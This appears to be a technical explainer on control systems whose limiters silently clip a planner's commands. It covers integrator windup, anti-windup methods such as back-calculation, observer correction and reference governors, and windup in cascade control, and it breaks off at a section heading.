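# When a high-level planner does not know its commands are being clipped

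## What does it mean for a planner's commands to be clipped without its knowledge?

A layered control system has a planner, which decides what to do, and a part that carries out the planner's commands. The planner may be a simple feedback controller, a neural network trained by trial and error, a language model or a human pilot. Its commands might be to drive at a certain speed, push with a certain force or fetch certain records. Below the planner there is usually a limiter, which alters any command that violates some limit and passes the rest on unchanged. Limiters are needed because motors can overheat, steering can turn only so far, and a robot arm can crush the part it is fitting. But many limiters alter commands without informing the planner, which then continues as if its original commands had been carried out.

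The simplest case needs only one number. Suppose a planner sets the speed of a delivery vehicle that may not exceed 10 metres per second in either direction. Write v for the commanded action, which is what the planner asked for, and u for the executed action, which is what the limiter let through. The limiter computes

u = min(max(v, −10), 10)

The inner function raises any command below −10 to −10, and the outer one lowers any command above 10 to 10. A request for 7 m/s comes out as 7, while requests for 12 and 400 both come out as 10. Engineers call this clipping. They call a command beyond the limit saturated, and pushing it further past the limit does not change the output. *Actuator saturation and anti wind-up*, Johansson's lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, writes the same function as u = sat(u_l) and observes that practically all control systems have limited actuation.

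Clipping loses information. Anyone who has v and the formula can work out u, but an executed speed of 10 could have come from any command of 10 or more. If a planner asks for 12 and records its request, the recorded speed doesn't match the vehicle's actual speed.

Real systems routinely clip commands. The control interface in *SuperSuit* (2026) turns an operator's torso movements into speed commands for a mobile robot, and it clips forward and sideways speed at 0.35 m/s and turning at 0.8 radians per second before the command reaches the robot's base. If an operator steps forward at 0.6 m/s, the robot moves at 0.35 m/s. The operator can watch the robot, but many planners have much less information. Saying that a planner "knows" a limit means only that it receives this information as an input or that a designer has built it in.

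### The kinds of limit

Limiters differ in what they do to a command that breaks the limit.

| Kind of limit | What the limiter does | The delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Cuts the command off at the largest permitted value | Asked for 12 m/s, it drives at 10 |
| Rate of change | Lets the executed action move only so far per second | Asked for 8 m/s from a standstill, it reaches 2 after one second and 4 after two |
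| Projection | Picks the permitted command nearest to the one requested | Asked for a fast, sharp turn, it makes the closest turn that will not tip it over |
| Fallback | Discards the command and uses a prepared one | Asked for 12 m/s, it stops |
| Partial drop | Carries out some of the request and ignores the rest | Asked for 8 m/s in the left lane, it drives at 8 m/s in any lane |

Course notes from the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* give everyday figures for limits on size and rate. A small electric motor might accept between 0 and 3 volts, and a car's front wheels might turn 30 degrees to either side. An aircraft's ailerons, the hinged surfaces on its wings, might move no faster than 130 degrees per second. A rate limit can alter a command that is well inside the size limit, as the request for 8 m/s shows. It also has a memory. If r is the largest permitted acceleration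 and Δt the time between commands, then

u_t = u_{t−1} + min(max(v_t − u_{t−1}, −rΔt), rΔt)

so the executed action depends on the previous executed action. A planner that has lost track of what the vehicle was doing a moment ago cannot predict what it will do next, even with r in hand.

Clipping each component of a command separately can also change the command's direction. If the planner commands 12 m/s forward and 5 m/s sideways and the limiter clips each component at 10 m/s, the vehicle moves at 10 and 5, which is slower than commanded and about four degrees off the commanded direction. Designers can preserve the direction by scaling all the components down by the same factor. The *Velocity Smoother* in Nav2, a navigation package for robots, offers this proportional scaling for its acceleration limits, but the option is off by default. The *kobuki velocity smoother* for the open-source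 Robot Operating System (ROS) always scales forward and turning speed together so that the robot keeps the same turning radius.

Projection generalises clipping. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) defines it as choosing the closest action, under some measure of distance, that a verification procedure has found safe. When the command is a single speed, this is the same as clipping, since 10 is the nearest permitted speed to 12. The survey distinguishes projection from replacement, which may substitute an action unrelated to the request, such as a random safe action or the output of a dedicated failsafe controller. The difference matters to a planner trying to interpret what happened, because a projected action still reflects some of the planner's request, while an emergency stop reflects almost none of it. Limiters that keep a system out of danger are called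 safety filters, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes them as usually designed to change the command as little as possible and to leave admissible commands unchanged.

Fallbacks need not involve danger. If the kobuki smoother receives no input for a short time while the robot is still moving, it inserts a zero-speed command in case the controller above it has crashed.

Partial dropping happens mostly in software. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent queries to commercial web services of the kind that language models now use as tools. One service searches for people by seniority and employer size. When a query gave the size range as "51-200", with a hyphen instead of the comma the service expected, the service dropped the range but still reported success. It returned 160,884 results, the same number as it returned without a size range.

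### Limits that depend on something the planner cannot see

A fixed cap of 10 m/s is easy for a planner to handle. Suppose instead that the limiter lowers the cap to 6 m/s when the motor is hot, and that the planner can't measure the motor's temperature. The formula becomes u = min(max(v, −c), c), where c depends on that temperature. A request for 8 m/s now produces 8 m/s when the motor is cool and 6 m/s when it is hot, with no other change that the planner can observe.

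Heat is a realistic example. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when any of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, put 5 kg on a Go2's back and had a learned controller walk it at 1 m/s. The robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The controller had no temperature input, so it could not directly detect that a shutdown was approaching. Other robots cap the torque of a hot motor instead of shutting down, but these are mostly fixed or slow-moving machines that don't fall over when they lose torque.

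Some hidden quantities, such as temperature, drift over tens of minutes, but others change many times a second. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi et al., 2026) studies simulated arms that insert pegs and thread nuts under a strict limit on contact force. The planner issues a target 15 times a second, and a lower-level controller converts it into force 120 times a second. The force a command produces depends on the controller's settings, the arm's motion, the previous command, and dead zones in which small commands have no effect. A command that is acceptable at one moment can therefore push too hard at the next, so a fixed clamp is not enough. The paper's limiter reads all these quantities directly and recomputes the permitted range at every step, while the learned planner works from sensor readings and recent history.

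A motion planner commonly checks geometry, meaning that the arm hits nothing and its joints stay in range, while a separate executor enforces limits on speed, acceleration and obstacles that vary with the robot's current state. A request can therefore pass the planner's check and still be infeasible for the executor. In *Executor-aware Candidate Selection via a Feasibility Certificate*, Choi, Hwang and Kim (2026) counted such cases on two simulated robots. Of 5,085 situations that passed the geometric check, 795 (about 16%) left the executor with no command that satisfied all its limits. The test grid was artificial and the geometric check deliberately thin, so the figure is better evidence that the mismatch exists than of how common it is in a factory. When no command satisfies every limit, the executor can still return the command that violates them least, so getting a command back is not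 evidence that the request was feasible.

### The rule, a notice, or only the outcome

What a planner can do about all this depends on the information it has, and there are three cases to keep apart.

The planner may have the clipping rule in advance. If the limit is fixed, the rule is enough, because the planner can compute that a command of 12 will result in u = 10. Designers can also let the planner choose only among permitted actions, which Krasowski and colleagues call action masking, so that there is nothing to override. If the limit moves, the planner also needs the current value of c to work out what the vehicle will do.

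The planner may instead receive a notice each time the limiter overrides it. A flag is enough to show that a command was changed, but the planner needs the executed value to know what it was changed to. ROS documentation describes a case that calls for this feedback, in which several controllers share one robot and a switch gives control to whichever has priority. A controller without priority keeps issuing commands as though it were the only one, while the robot does something different. One remedy is to feed the velocity actually sent to the robot back to the smoothing component, and the kobuki smoother has an input for this.

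Clipping is "silent" when the planner sees only the outcome. If the planner asks for 12 m/s and a sensor shows 10, the cause could be a limiter, but it could equally be a slope, a carpet or a heavy load. The ROS documentation lists all three as reasons robots fail to reach the requested speed. The right response depends on the cause, because more effort may help on a slope but is useless against a limiter.

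Some components don't even check the outcome of their commands. By default, Nav2's velocity smoother assumes the robot is moving at the last velocity the smoother commanded. Measured speed is useful only if it arrives often and with little delay, and Nav2's documentation calls the default a good assumption if the acceleration limits are set appropriately. The assumption is no longer good when something downstream of the smoother changes the command.

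### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard account, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The rule that picks the action is the policy, today usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also train a critic, which estimates how much future reward follows an action in a given state. Control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and they aim to minimise a penalty rather than maximise a reward.

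Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines credit assignment as determining which actions to credit or blame for an outcome. This is very hard with heat, which builds up slowly. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heating in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but raises the temperature at which it settles by roughly twenty degrees. Training episodes last a few seconds, so a reward based on temperature is almost the same for a gait that will overheat the robot as for one that will not. They therefore rewarded low predicted final temperatures. The retrained robot, still without a temperature input, walked for 174 minutes with the same load before its battery ran out.

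Each of these definitions speaks of "the action", and with a limiter in place there are two. The policy produced v, while the reward depends on u. (The "clipping" in PPO, a popular training algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a different thing: it limits the incentive to change an action's probability during a training update and touches no command sent to a machine.)

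### Three harms

A limit can reduce performance even when the planner knows about it. For example, a vehicle capped at 10 m/s arrives later than one that can reach 12 m/s. The harms that matter here are the additional ones that a planner could avoid if it knew about the limit. The University of Illinois notes make this distinction for feedback controllers. Saturation slows the response, and if the controller doesn't account for it, the system can also overshoot its target and oscillate. Correcting the controller removes the overshoot, but the response stays slow because the limit is physical.

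Clipping can make the planner's stored state wrong. Suppose the planner tracks its position by adding up the speeds it asked for. If it commands 12 m/s for a minute but the vehicle is held to 10 m/s, it places the vehicle 720 metres down the road when the vehicle has gone only 600. Murphy's general scheme has the same weakness, since the agent updates its internal state from the previous state, the new observation and the action it chose. So do controllers that simulate the machine they control, because the simulation "does not reflect reality" during saturation, as Johansson notes. The resulting drift in a controller's stored state is called windup.

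A learning planner can also draw the wrong conclusions from clipped commands. Suppose it asks for 12 m/s all day, its commands are capped at 10 m/s, and the battery lasts the shift. It then attributes the energy use of 10 m/s to 12 m/s. If it tries 15 m/s and sees no difference, it has evidence that going faster than 12 m/s uses no extra energy. These mistakes may never matter if the cap is permanent, but if someone raises it, the battery will run flat before the shift ends.

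The last problem is false reports. The vehicle's log gives an average speed of 12 m/s, and whoever schedules the next delivery relies on it. Li and colleagues' people search asked for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the range written with a comma, the query returned 28,417 people. With a hyphen, the response still carried the standard success code, but an agent that passed on the total would give its user a figure more than five times too high.

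## What does clipping do to a controller's memory, and how is it corrected?

Most feedback controllers carry a stored value from one command to the next, and clipping can corrupt it. The best-known case is the integral term in proportional-integral (PI) control. PI control is a form of PID control, which can also include a derivative term that reacts to how fast the error is changing. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey in which 97% of over eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills used PID control.

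### How an integral winds up

A PI controller compares a target r with a measurement y and works from the error e = r − y. Its command is

v = K(e + (1/T_i) ∫ e dt)

The proportional part, Ke, responds to the present error. On its own it usually leaves the machine short of its target. For example, a vehicle climbing a slope needs a constant push, but a purely proportional controller pushes only while there is an error. The integral part adds up past errors, so it keeps rising as long as the vehicle is too slow. The integral time T_i sets how quickly it rises. If the system ever settles, the error must be zero, which Åström and Murray call "the magic of integral action", because any remaining error would keep the integral changing.

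Windup happens for the same reason. When the command is beyond a limit, the machine can't reach its target, so the error never gets to zero and the integral keeps growing. This has no effect on the machine, which is already at its limit. But when the target later comes down, the integral has to shrink before the executed action can change, and it shrinks only while the error has the opposite sign.

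The delivery vehicle with its cap of 10 m/s shows this in numbers. Suppose that the vehicle reaches the executed speed at once, so that its speed equals u, and that the controller has only an integral part. At each step it updates its command by half the error:

v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.5(r − u_t)

The vehicle is driving at its top speed of 10 m/s, with v = 10, when someone sets a target of 12. The vehicle can't go faster, so the error stays at 2 and v rises by 1 at every step, reaching 30 after 20 steps. The target then drops to 5. The error becomes −5 and v falls by 2.5 per step, but after eight steps v is only back to 10 and the vehicle is still driving at full speed. It slows on the ninth step, when v reaches 7.5.

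Real machines also have inertia, so the delay usually shows up as overshoot. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6° slope five seconds into the run. The throttle saturates and the car slows, then recovers slowly because the engine's force only slightly exceeds the pull of gravity down the slope. The car is back at its set speed after about 25 seconds, but by then the integral is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and does not settle until about 40 seconds.

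Windup can also produce repeated swings. *PID Control*, a chapter of Åström and Hägglund's textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006), shows a simulated process in which the control signal flips between its upper and lower limits several times after a large change of target before the system settles. This happens because a large integral shifts the range of measurements in which the controller can respond, and the process is moving so fast when it reaches that range that it crosses it almost at once. For example, with K = 2 and a stored integral term of 30, the vehicle would have to exceed its target by 10 m/s before the command dropped back to the cap of 10.

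*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes windup in robot joints as "a routine operating condition", since large changes of target and load are common there. In heating and ventilation, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), windup is the most frequently documented fault of integral action. It often develops without any equipment at its limit, when someone turns the plant off and the controller keeps adding up the error. The valve then saturates after the restart. The preferred remedy in the guidance that the review describes is to disable the controller whenever the plant is off.

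### Stopping the integral

Anti-windup is any scheme that keeps a controller's stored state consistent with what the machine is actually doing. The most direct scheme, called conditional integration or clamping, is to stop adding up errors under certain conditions, and how well it works depends on which conditions are chosen.

Suppose the designer freezes the integral whenever v is at or beyond the limit. In the example, v then stays at 10 while the target is 12, as intended. But when the target falls to 5, v is still at 10, so the integral stays frozen and the vehicle drives at 10 m/s indefinitely. *PID Control* warns that the integral can get stuck this way, both under this rule and under another popular one that freezes the integral whenever the error is large. An exercise in Åström and Murray's book gives an example of the second rule. The command is the error plus the stored integral,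 and the integral updates only when the error is smaller than 1 in magnitude. If the integral is 3 and the error is −3, the command is zero and the process doesn't move. The error is too large for the integral to update, so the system stays 3 units from its target indefinitely.

To avoid this, *PID Control* recommends freezing the integral only when the command is saturated and the update would push it further past the limit. In the example, v stays at 10 while the target is 12. When the target falls to 5, the update is downward, so the controller applies it and the vehicle slows to 7.5 m/s on the first step.

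With that rule, conditional integration works about as well as the more elaborate schemes on simple loops. It performed very little differently from back-calculation, the method described next, in the chapter's simulation. But it adds a switch to the controller, and switches are hard to analyse. Åström and Murray set their exercise to illustrate "the difficulties of introducing ad hoc nonlinearities without careful analysis".

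### Feeding back the gap

Back-calculation leaves the integral running and adds a correction for the gap between the executed and the commanded action:

v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.5(r − u_t) + 0.5(u_t − v_t)

When the limiter changes nothing, u equals v and the new term is zero, so the controller behaves as designed. When v is above the cap, the term is negative and pulls v back. With a target of 12, v rises from 10 to 11, then 11.5, and settles at 12, where the error adds 1 at each step and the gap subtracts 1. When the target drops to 5, the next command is 12 − 2.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the vehicle slows to 8.5 m/s on the first step. If each step lasts a second, the uncorrected vehicle travels 38 metres further than the corrected one before both settle at 5 m/s.

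*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle, refers to the gap as the "control deficiency". In continuous time the integral term I of a PI controller obeys

dI/dt = (K/T_i)e + (1/T_t)(u − v)

where T_t is the tracking time constant. A small T_t pulls the integral back quickly. While the command is saturated it settles at

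v = u_lim + (K T_t/T_i)e

with u_lim standing for the limit. So v always stays somewhat beyond the limit, by an amount that the designer can choose. In the delivery example a weaker correction, 0.1 in place of 0.5, lets v climb to 18.8 in the 20 steps, and the speed then first moves on the third step.

| Scheme in the delivery example | v after 20 steps at a target of 12 | First change of speed after the target drops to 5 |
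|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30 | Step 9, to 7.5 m/s |
| Freeze whenever saturated | 10 | Never |
| Freeze only if the update would worsen saturation | 10 | Step 1, to 7.5 m/s |
| Back-calculation, factor 0.1 | 18.8 | Step 3, to 9.6 m/s |
| Back-calculation, factor 0.5 | 12 | Step 1, to 8.5 m/s |
| Back-calculation, factor 1 | 11 | Step 1, to 7.5 m/s |

When the factor is 1, v_t cancels out of the formula, leaving v_{t+1} = u_t + 0.5(r − u_t). The controller then computes its next command from what the vehicle did, without using its own previous command. Early industrial controllers worked this way because of how they were built. According to *PID Control*, a motor drove the valve directly and also did the integrating, so integration stopped when the valve reached its limit. Manufacturers of later analogue controllers had methods to counter windup but often kept them as trade secrets,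 and engineers rediscovered the problem when they began programming controllers on computers.

There are two reasons not to use the strongest correction, even though the table might suggest it is best. First, *Control problem in millimeter-wave adaptive optics* (2026) warns that too large a gain can make the input chatter. This happens in the delivery example with a factor of 2.5. The correction moves v from above the cap to below it, the error pushes it up again, and the vehicle ends up alternating between 10 and 9.7 m/s although its target is 12 m/s.

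Noise is the other reason. Suppose a faulty sensor reading drives the command to 60 for a single step. The cap holds the vehicle to 10 m/s, so the gap is −50, and a factor of 0.5 subtracts 25 from an integral that was correct. Controllers with a derivative term are especially prone to this, since a brief jump in the measurement makes the derivative very large. Calerga's *PID Windup*, a set of interactive exercises that accompanies the textbook, includes a case in which one short measurement pulse causes a large disturbance afterwards, and the student increases T_t to see the effect.

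Designers therefore use rules of thumb. *PID Control* advises a T_t between the derivative time T_d and the integral time T_i, and mentions √(T_i T_d) as a suggestion. Calerga also suggests the average of T_i and T_d. These rules come from experience and simulation, but a proof supports the upper bound in at least one common case. Another of Åström and Murray's exercises is to show that a PI controller with back-calculation is stable on a process that simply integrates its input if T_t is smaller than T_i.

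Conditional integration and back-calculation are now standard methods. MathWorks, which makes widely used engineering software, offers both as settings in its PID block.

### Where the executed action comes from

Back-calculation requires the value of u, the limiter's output. *PID Control* allows the controller to either measure u or compute it from a model of the limiter, but the model can give the wrong value when the cap changes.

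A planner that relies on a model of its limits is protected only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the hot motor lowers the cap from 10 to 6 m/s, but the controller's model still has the old value. With a target of 12, the vehicle drives at 6 and v settles at 16, because the model puts the gap at 6 when it is really 10. When the target drops to 5, the speed doesn't change until the eleventh step. With a controller that measures u, v is 12 and the vehicle responds on the third step. Even the wrong model is much better than no correction, since v would then rise by 3 at every step for as long as the target stayed at 12.

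The correction works just as well when something other than a cap determines the executed action. In many plants, an operator can switch a controller to manual and set the valve by hand. The controller's integral can then wind up, as it can when a controller loses priority on a shared robot. If the controller receives the action that was applied, the back-calculation term pulls v towards that action. The operator can then switch back to automatic without a jolt, which engineers call bumpless transfer.

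### The same fault in a state estimate

A planner that tracks the vehicle's position by adding up its own commands drifts in the same way. If it commands 12 m/s for 20 seconds while the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, it estimates a position of 240 m instead of 200 m. With the wound-up commands from the earlier example, which rose from 10 to 29 m/s over the 20 seconds, the estimate would be 390 m.

A position sensor limits the drift but doesn't remove it. Controllers usually combine prediction and measurement in an observer, which simulates the machine and nudges the simulation towards each new reading. For the vehicle, with p for the measured position and p̂ for the estimate, one such observer is

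p̂_{t+1} = p̂_t + v_t + 0.2(p_t − p̂_t)

At every step, the prediction moves another 2 m ahead of the vehicle, and the nudge removes a fifth of the total discrepancy. The two balance when the estimate is 10 m ahead, and it stays there for as long as the clipping lasts. A stronger nudge would reduce the discrepancy but also let more sensor noise into the estimate.

The correction is to replace v_t with u_t, and nothing else about the controller has to change. The prediction then moves at the same speed as the vehicle, and any remaining error shrinks by a fifth each second. Johansson demonstrates the change on a simulated servo whose original controller becomes unstable after large changes of target. Giving the observer the executed action reduces the overshoot and removes the instability. He notes that this change is often enough to get reasonable performance.

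*Windup Prevention When Using Davison's Approach to Disturbance Rejection* (Hippe, 2005) gives an example of a controller that has an observer and a feedback law but no integral. The actuator's limit is 0.2. Without the correction, the step response is badly distorted, because the controller's own dynamics barely damp out once clipping cuts them off from the machine. Using the executed action as the observer's input removes the distortion completely.

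The same paper identifies a case in which correcting the action in the observer is not enough. Some controllers contain a separate model of a persistent disturbance, such as a vibration at a known frequency. The input to that model is the tracking error, not the action, so the correction does not reach it and it still winds up. Hippe has to restructure the controller so that the executed action reaches the disturbance model too, because every stored quantity that can drift during saturation needs its own correction.

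### One form for many controllers

By the late 1980s engineers had a collection of ad hoc schemes for avoiding windup, each suited to a particular kind of controller. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviews several of them and then presents a general procedure that unifies them.

A general form appears in KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010), a set of lecture slides. It treats any controller's memory as though it were an observer's estimate. Write x for whatever the controller stores. A linear controller that works from the error has the form

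dx/dt = Fx + Ge,  v = Cx + De

where F describes how the memory evolves by itself, G how errors enter it, C how it shapes the command, and D how strongly the present error acts on the command directly. The anti-windup version adds one term:

dx/dt = Fx + Ge + M(u − v)

The correction term is zero without saturation. During saturation, u is constant and the memory evolves according to F − MC. The designer picks M to make F − MC stable, so old content fades instead of growing. For a PI controller, the memory is the accumulated error, F is zero, and F − MC equals −1/T_t, so the general form reduces to back-calculation.

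The form leaves open which M to choose. Raymond Hanus and colleagues had proposed an answer in 1987 under the name of the conditioning technique, which rests on the idea of a realisable reference: the target that would have led the controller to ask for exactly what the machine did. It is

r* = r + (u − v)/D

and the controller updates its memory as if the target had been r* all along. Suppose a heavier vehicle is moving at 6 m/s with a target of 12, and its PI controller has K = 1 and a stored integral term of 6. It commands 6 + 6 = 12 and the limiter passes 10. With a target of 10 the command would have been 4 + 6 = 10, so r* is 10, and the integral grows on an error of 4 instead of 6. In the general form this amounts to choosing M = G/D, and for a PI controller it means setting T_t equal to T_i. The designer has nothing to tune.

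Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996), in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, judged conditioning the most suitable strategy for usual applications. Hanus was reviewing his own method, but the review makes an exception for cases where the limits on the input are too restrictive, and recommends a scheme with a tunable parameter there. Conditioning also divides by D, so it can't be applied to a controller like the one in the delivery example, where the present error has no direct effect on the command. It accounts only for the present step, so a target that the actuator can just reach now may lead to a state from which it can't reach the next one. Hippe reports that specialists called this the technique's "short sightedness".

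### Guarantees

All the schemes so far keep the controller's memory well behaved while the command is saturated. However, Johansson points out that although his servo loop is stable when nothing saturates and the controller is stable when the command stays saturated, neither fact guarantees stability when the loop keeps moving in and out of saturation. He recommends trying to establish stability with a separate test, simulating the loop, and redesigning the controller to use less control effort if the result is unsatisfactory.

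Tarbouriech and Turner's survey *Anti-windup design* covers the methods that began to emerge at the end of the twentieth century to close this gap. They let the designer prove stability in advance by stating the requirement as a set of matrix inequalities and having a computer search for correction gains that satisfy them. Some of the guarantees are global, meaning they hold from any starting state, and others are local and hold only within some region.

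*A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2009) describes two families of anti-windup methods. One, direct linear anti-windup, keeps the general idea of the observer form. A linear filter takes in the difference between u and v and adds corrections to the controller's state and output. The calculation used to choose the filter accounts for the whole loop, including the machine.

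Model recovery anti-windup instead runs a copy of the machine's dynamics, with the gap between the commanded and executed values as its input. The copy's state is the difference between the machine's actual state and the state it would have reached without the limit. If the controller commands 12 m/s for 20 seconds and the machine executes 10 m/s, the copy's state reaches −40 m. The scheme subtracts this from the measured 200 m and gives the controller 240 m, so the controller still receives the response it was designed for. A separate feedback law makes up the missing 40 m when the actuator has spare capacity. The main controller never needs to handle saturation, but only because another component tracks its effect exactly.

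Both families need a model of the machine, and their guarantees apply to that model, not necessarily to the machine itself. Designing them also takes more work than choosing a single time constant, which may be why standard PID blocks have the simple schemes built in.

### Changing the target before the limit is reached

The methods above correct the controller's state after a command has gone too far, but it is also possible to prevent that from happening. The crudest way is to restrict how far or how fast the target can move. *PID Control* notes that this tends to be overcautious and reduces performance, and that it doesn't help when a disturbance pushes the command to its limit.

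A reference governor does the same job by prediction. It sits between whoever sets the target and the controller, and passes on a modified target w:

w_t = w_{t−1} + κ(r_t − w_{t−1}),  0 ≤ κ ≤ 1

At each step the governor uses a model to predict what would happen if it held w constant from then on, and picks the largest κ for which the prediction stays within every limit. If κ = 1, it passes on the requested target unchanged. If κ = 0, it keeps the previous target, which was safe when the governor chose it. Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving steadily at 5 m/s and the planner requests 12 m/s. The governor chooses κ = 5/7, which gives w = 10 m/s. The controller brings the vehicle up to 10 m/s and v never exceeds the cap, so there is no windup to correct. When the target returns to 5 m/s, the vehicle slows to 7.5 m/s on the first step.

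*Design of Reference Governor for Linear Systems with Input Constraints* uses this approach to keep the predicted input within its limits while changing the requested target as little as possible. Governors can also enforce limits on the machine's state, such as a temperature or a tilt angle, which anti-windup schemes don't address. The related command governor adjusts each component of the target separately, so it can avoid slowing a vehicle's forward motion when only the turn was too sharp. However, it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

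*Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) surveys the field and describes governors as additions to already stable systems. A governor can't stabilise a loop by itself. It depends on its model, and it must keep a margin for the worst disturbances it can't measure. This margin makes the machine slower than necessary on the many occasions when the worst doesn't happen.

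Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, describe the governor as a supervisor for targets that come from a human operator or from "a higher-level planner in autonomous vehicles". The governor is another limiter on that planner's commands, as when the planner commands 12 and the controller receives 10. If the planner has memory and does not receive w, windup still occurs, but in the planner instead of the controller. The next section covers this problem along with rate limits.

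### What no correction can do

Anti-windup schemes do not raise the actuator's limit, so in every row of the table the vehicle drives at 10 m/s for as long as the target is 12 m/s. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, lists the two traditional ways to avoid saturation. One is to fit a larger actuator, which adds expense and weight and uses more energy. The other is to make the controller slow enough that it seldom gets near the limits.

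With a machine that is unstable by itself, lack of strength can be fatal. Take a quantity z that grows by 10% at each step unless something counteracts it, as the tilt of a balancing robot does, and an actuator that can add or remove at most 10:

z_{t+1} = 1.1z_t + u_t

The strongest correction takes z from 99 to 108.9 − 10 = 98.9, so the system can slowly recover, but it takes z from 101 to 111.1 − 10 = 101.1, and z grows further with every later step. No controller can bring the system back from beyond 100, however accurate its memory. Any guarantee for such a system can therefore only be local, and the designer has to keep z well away from 100.

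Finally, a controller with nothing stored can still misbehave. Suppose a vehicle has to stop at a marked point, and the planner commands its acceleration by

v = −p − 2s

where p is its position relative to the mark and s its speed. The rule uses only current measurements. Without a limit it brings the vehicle to rest at the mark with no overshoot from any starting distance. Now cap the acceleration at 1 m/s² in either direction and start the vehicle 100 m short of the mark. It accelerates for about 12 seconds before the rule calls for braking. By then it is doing about 12 m/s with roughly 25 m to go, and it needs some 75 m to stop. It overshoots by 51 m, comes back too fast and overshoots by 18 m on the other side. The controller has no memory to wind up, but the vehicle has speed, which it can't shed quickly enough.

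Hippe calls this plant windup, and distinguishes it from the controller windup that the observer correction removes. In his example, the response still oscillates with the observer correction in place. The general cure is to issue smaller commands. When the stopping vehicle starts 100 m away, the gentler rule v = −0.01p − 0.2s never commands more than 1 m/s², and the vehicle stops at the mark without overshooting. But this rule takes ten times as long to make a half-metre correction, which the faster rule handled well. Hippe therefore adds a component that changes the loop's behaviour to that of a slower, provably safe feedback law only when saturation occurs. This removes the oscillation in his example and leaves the fast response unchanged for small corrections, which don't cause saturation.

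## What happens when the limit sits several layers below the planner?

Anti-windup protects a controller from limits on its own output. In a layered system, the limit may instead apply to a controller further down. The textbook *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* defines cascade control as one feedback controller adjusting the target of another. The upper controller is called the primary and the lower one the secondary. A typical pair is a temperature controller that sets the target for a flow controller, which operates a valve.

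### Windup one level up

Suppose steam heats a tank to a temperature of T = 20 + f degrees, where f is the steam flow in kilograms per hour. The temperature controller may request any flow s between 0 and 100, and it updates its request by half the temperature error:

s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.5(r − T_t)

The flow controller normally delivers what the temperature controller requests, so the flow f equals the request s. In this example, low steam pressure limits the flow to 60 kg/h even with the valve fully open. The tank is at 80 °C, with s = 60, when someone raises the target to 85 °C. The flow can't increase, so the error stays at 5 degrees and the request rises by 2.5 kg/h per step, reaching 90 after 12 steps. If the target then drops to 70 °C, the request falls by 5 kg/h per step, but the flow doesn't change until the seventh step, when the request falls below 60.

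This will still happen even if the flow controller has perfect anti-windup. The temperature controller's own anti-windup doesn't help either, because a request of 90 is within its permitted range and the limit it has hit is the valve's, two levels down.

In *Double back calculation for cascade control*, Leal, Hoyo and colleagues (2020) name saturation of the inner controller as the most common cause of this problem. It also occurs when an operator switches the inner controller to manual or gives it a local target. They found only a few papers that mention the issue, although cascades are common in industry. Plants have relied on features that equipment makers build into the controllers.

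### Feeding back what the lower loop achieved

One such feature is external-reset feedback. The upper controller builds its next request on the flow that the lower loop achieved, not on its own previous request:

s_{t+1} = f_t + 0.5(r − T_t)

With the valve fully open and a target of 85, the request now stays at 62.5. When the target drops to 70, the next request is 60 − 5 = 55 and the flow responds on the first step. This is back-calculation at full strength, using the lower loop's measurement instead of the limiter's output. In *The power of external-reset feedback*, Shinskey (2006) considers it the most satisfactory way to prevent windup.

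External-reset feedback also helps when the lower loop is merely slow. Suppose the steam pressure is back to normal, but the valve moves so slowly that the flow can change by only 1 kg/h per step. The tank is at 80 °C and the target rises to 90 °C. Without the feedback, the requested flow has reached 87.5 kg/h by the time the tank gets to 90 °C, so the actual flow keeps rising and the temperature peaks at 97 °C, even though nothing has reached a size limit. With the feedback, the request stays close to the actual flow and the tank reaches 90 °C without overshooting. ISA's *Use External Reset Feedback for Cascade Control and Slow Final Control Elements* therefore advises turning it on wherever the controlled equipment may respond more slowly than the controller's output changes.

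External-reset feedback leaves a steady error if the lower loop never quite delivers what the upper one requests. Suppose a poorly designed flow controller always settles 2 kg/h short. An ordinary integral would raise the request by 2 kg/h and remove the temperature error. With external-reset feedback, the equation balances only when 0.5(r − T) = 2, so the tank stays 4 degrees too cold. Leal and colleagues describe an industrial workaround that tracks the lower loop's measurement only while that loop is saturated, which avoids the error but requires a signal to switch the upper controller's tracking on and off.

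A controller that contains a model of the plant can use the same measurement to apply the observer correction one level higher. In *Cascade IMC*, the measured flow drives both the real process and the upper controller's model of it, so the model's prediction stays realistic when the valve reaches its limit.

### Which signals travel upward

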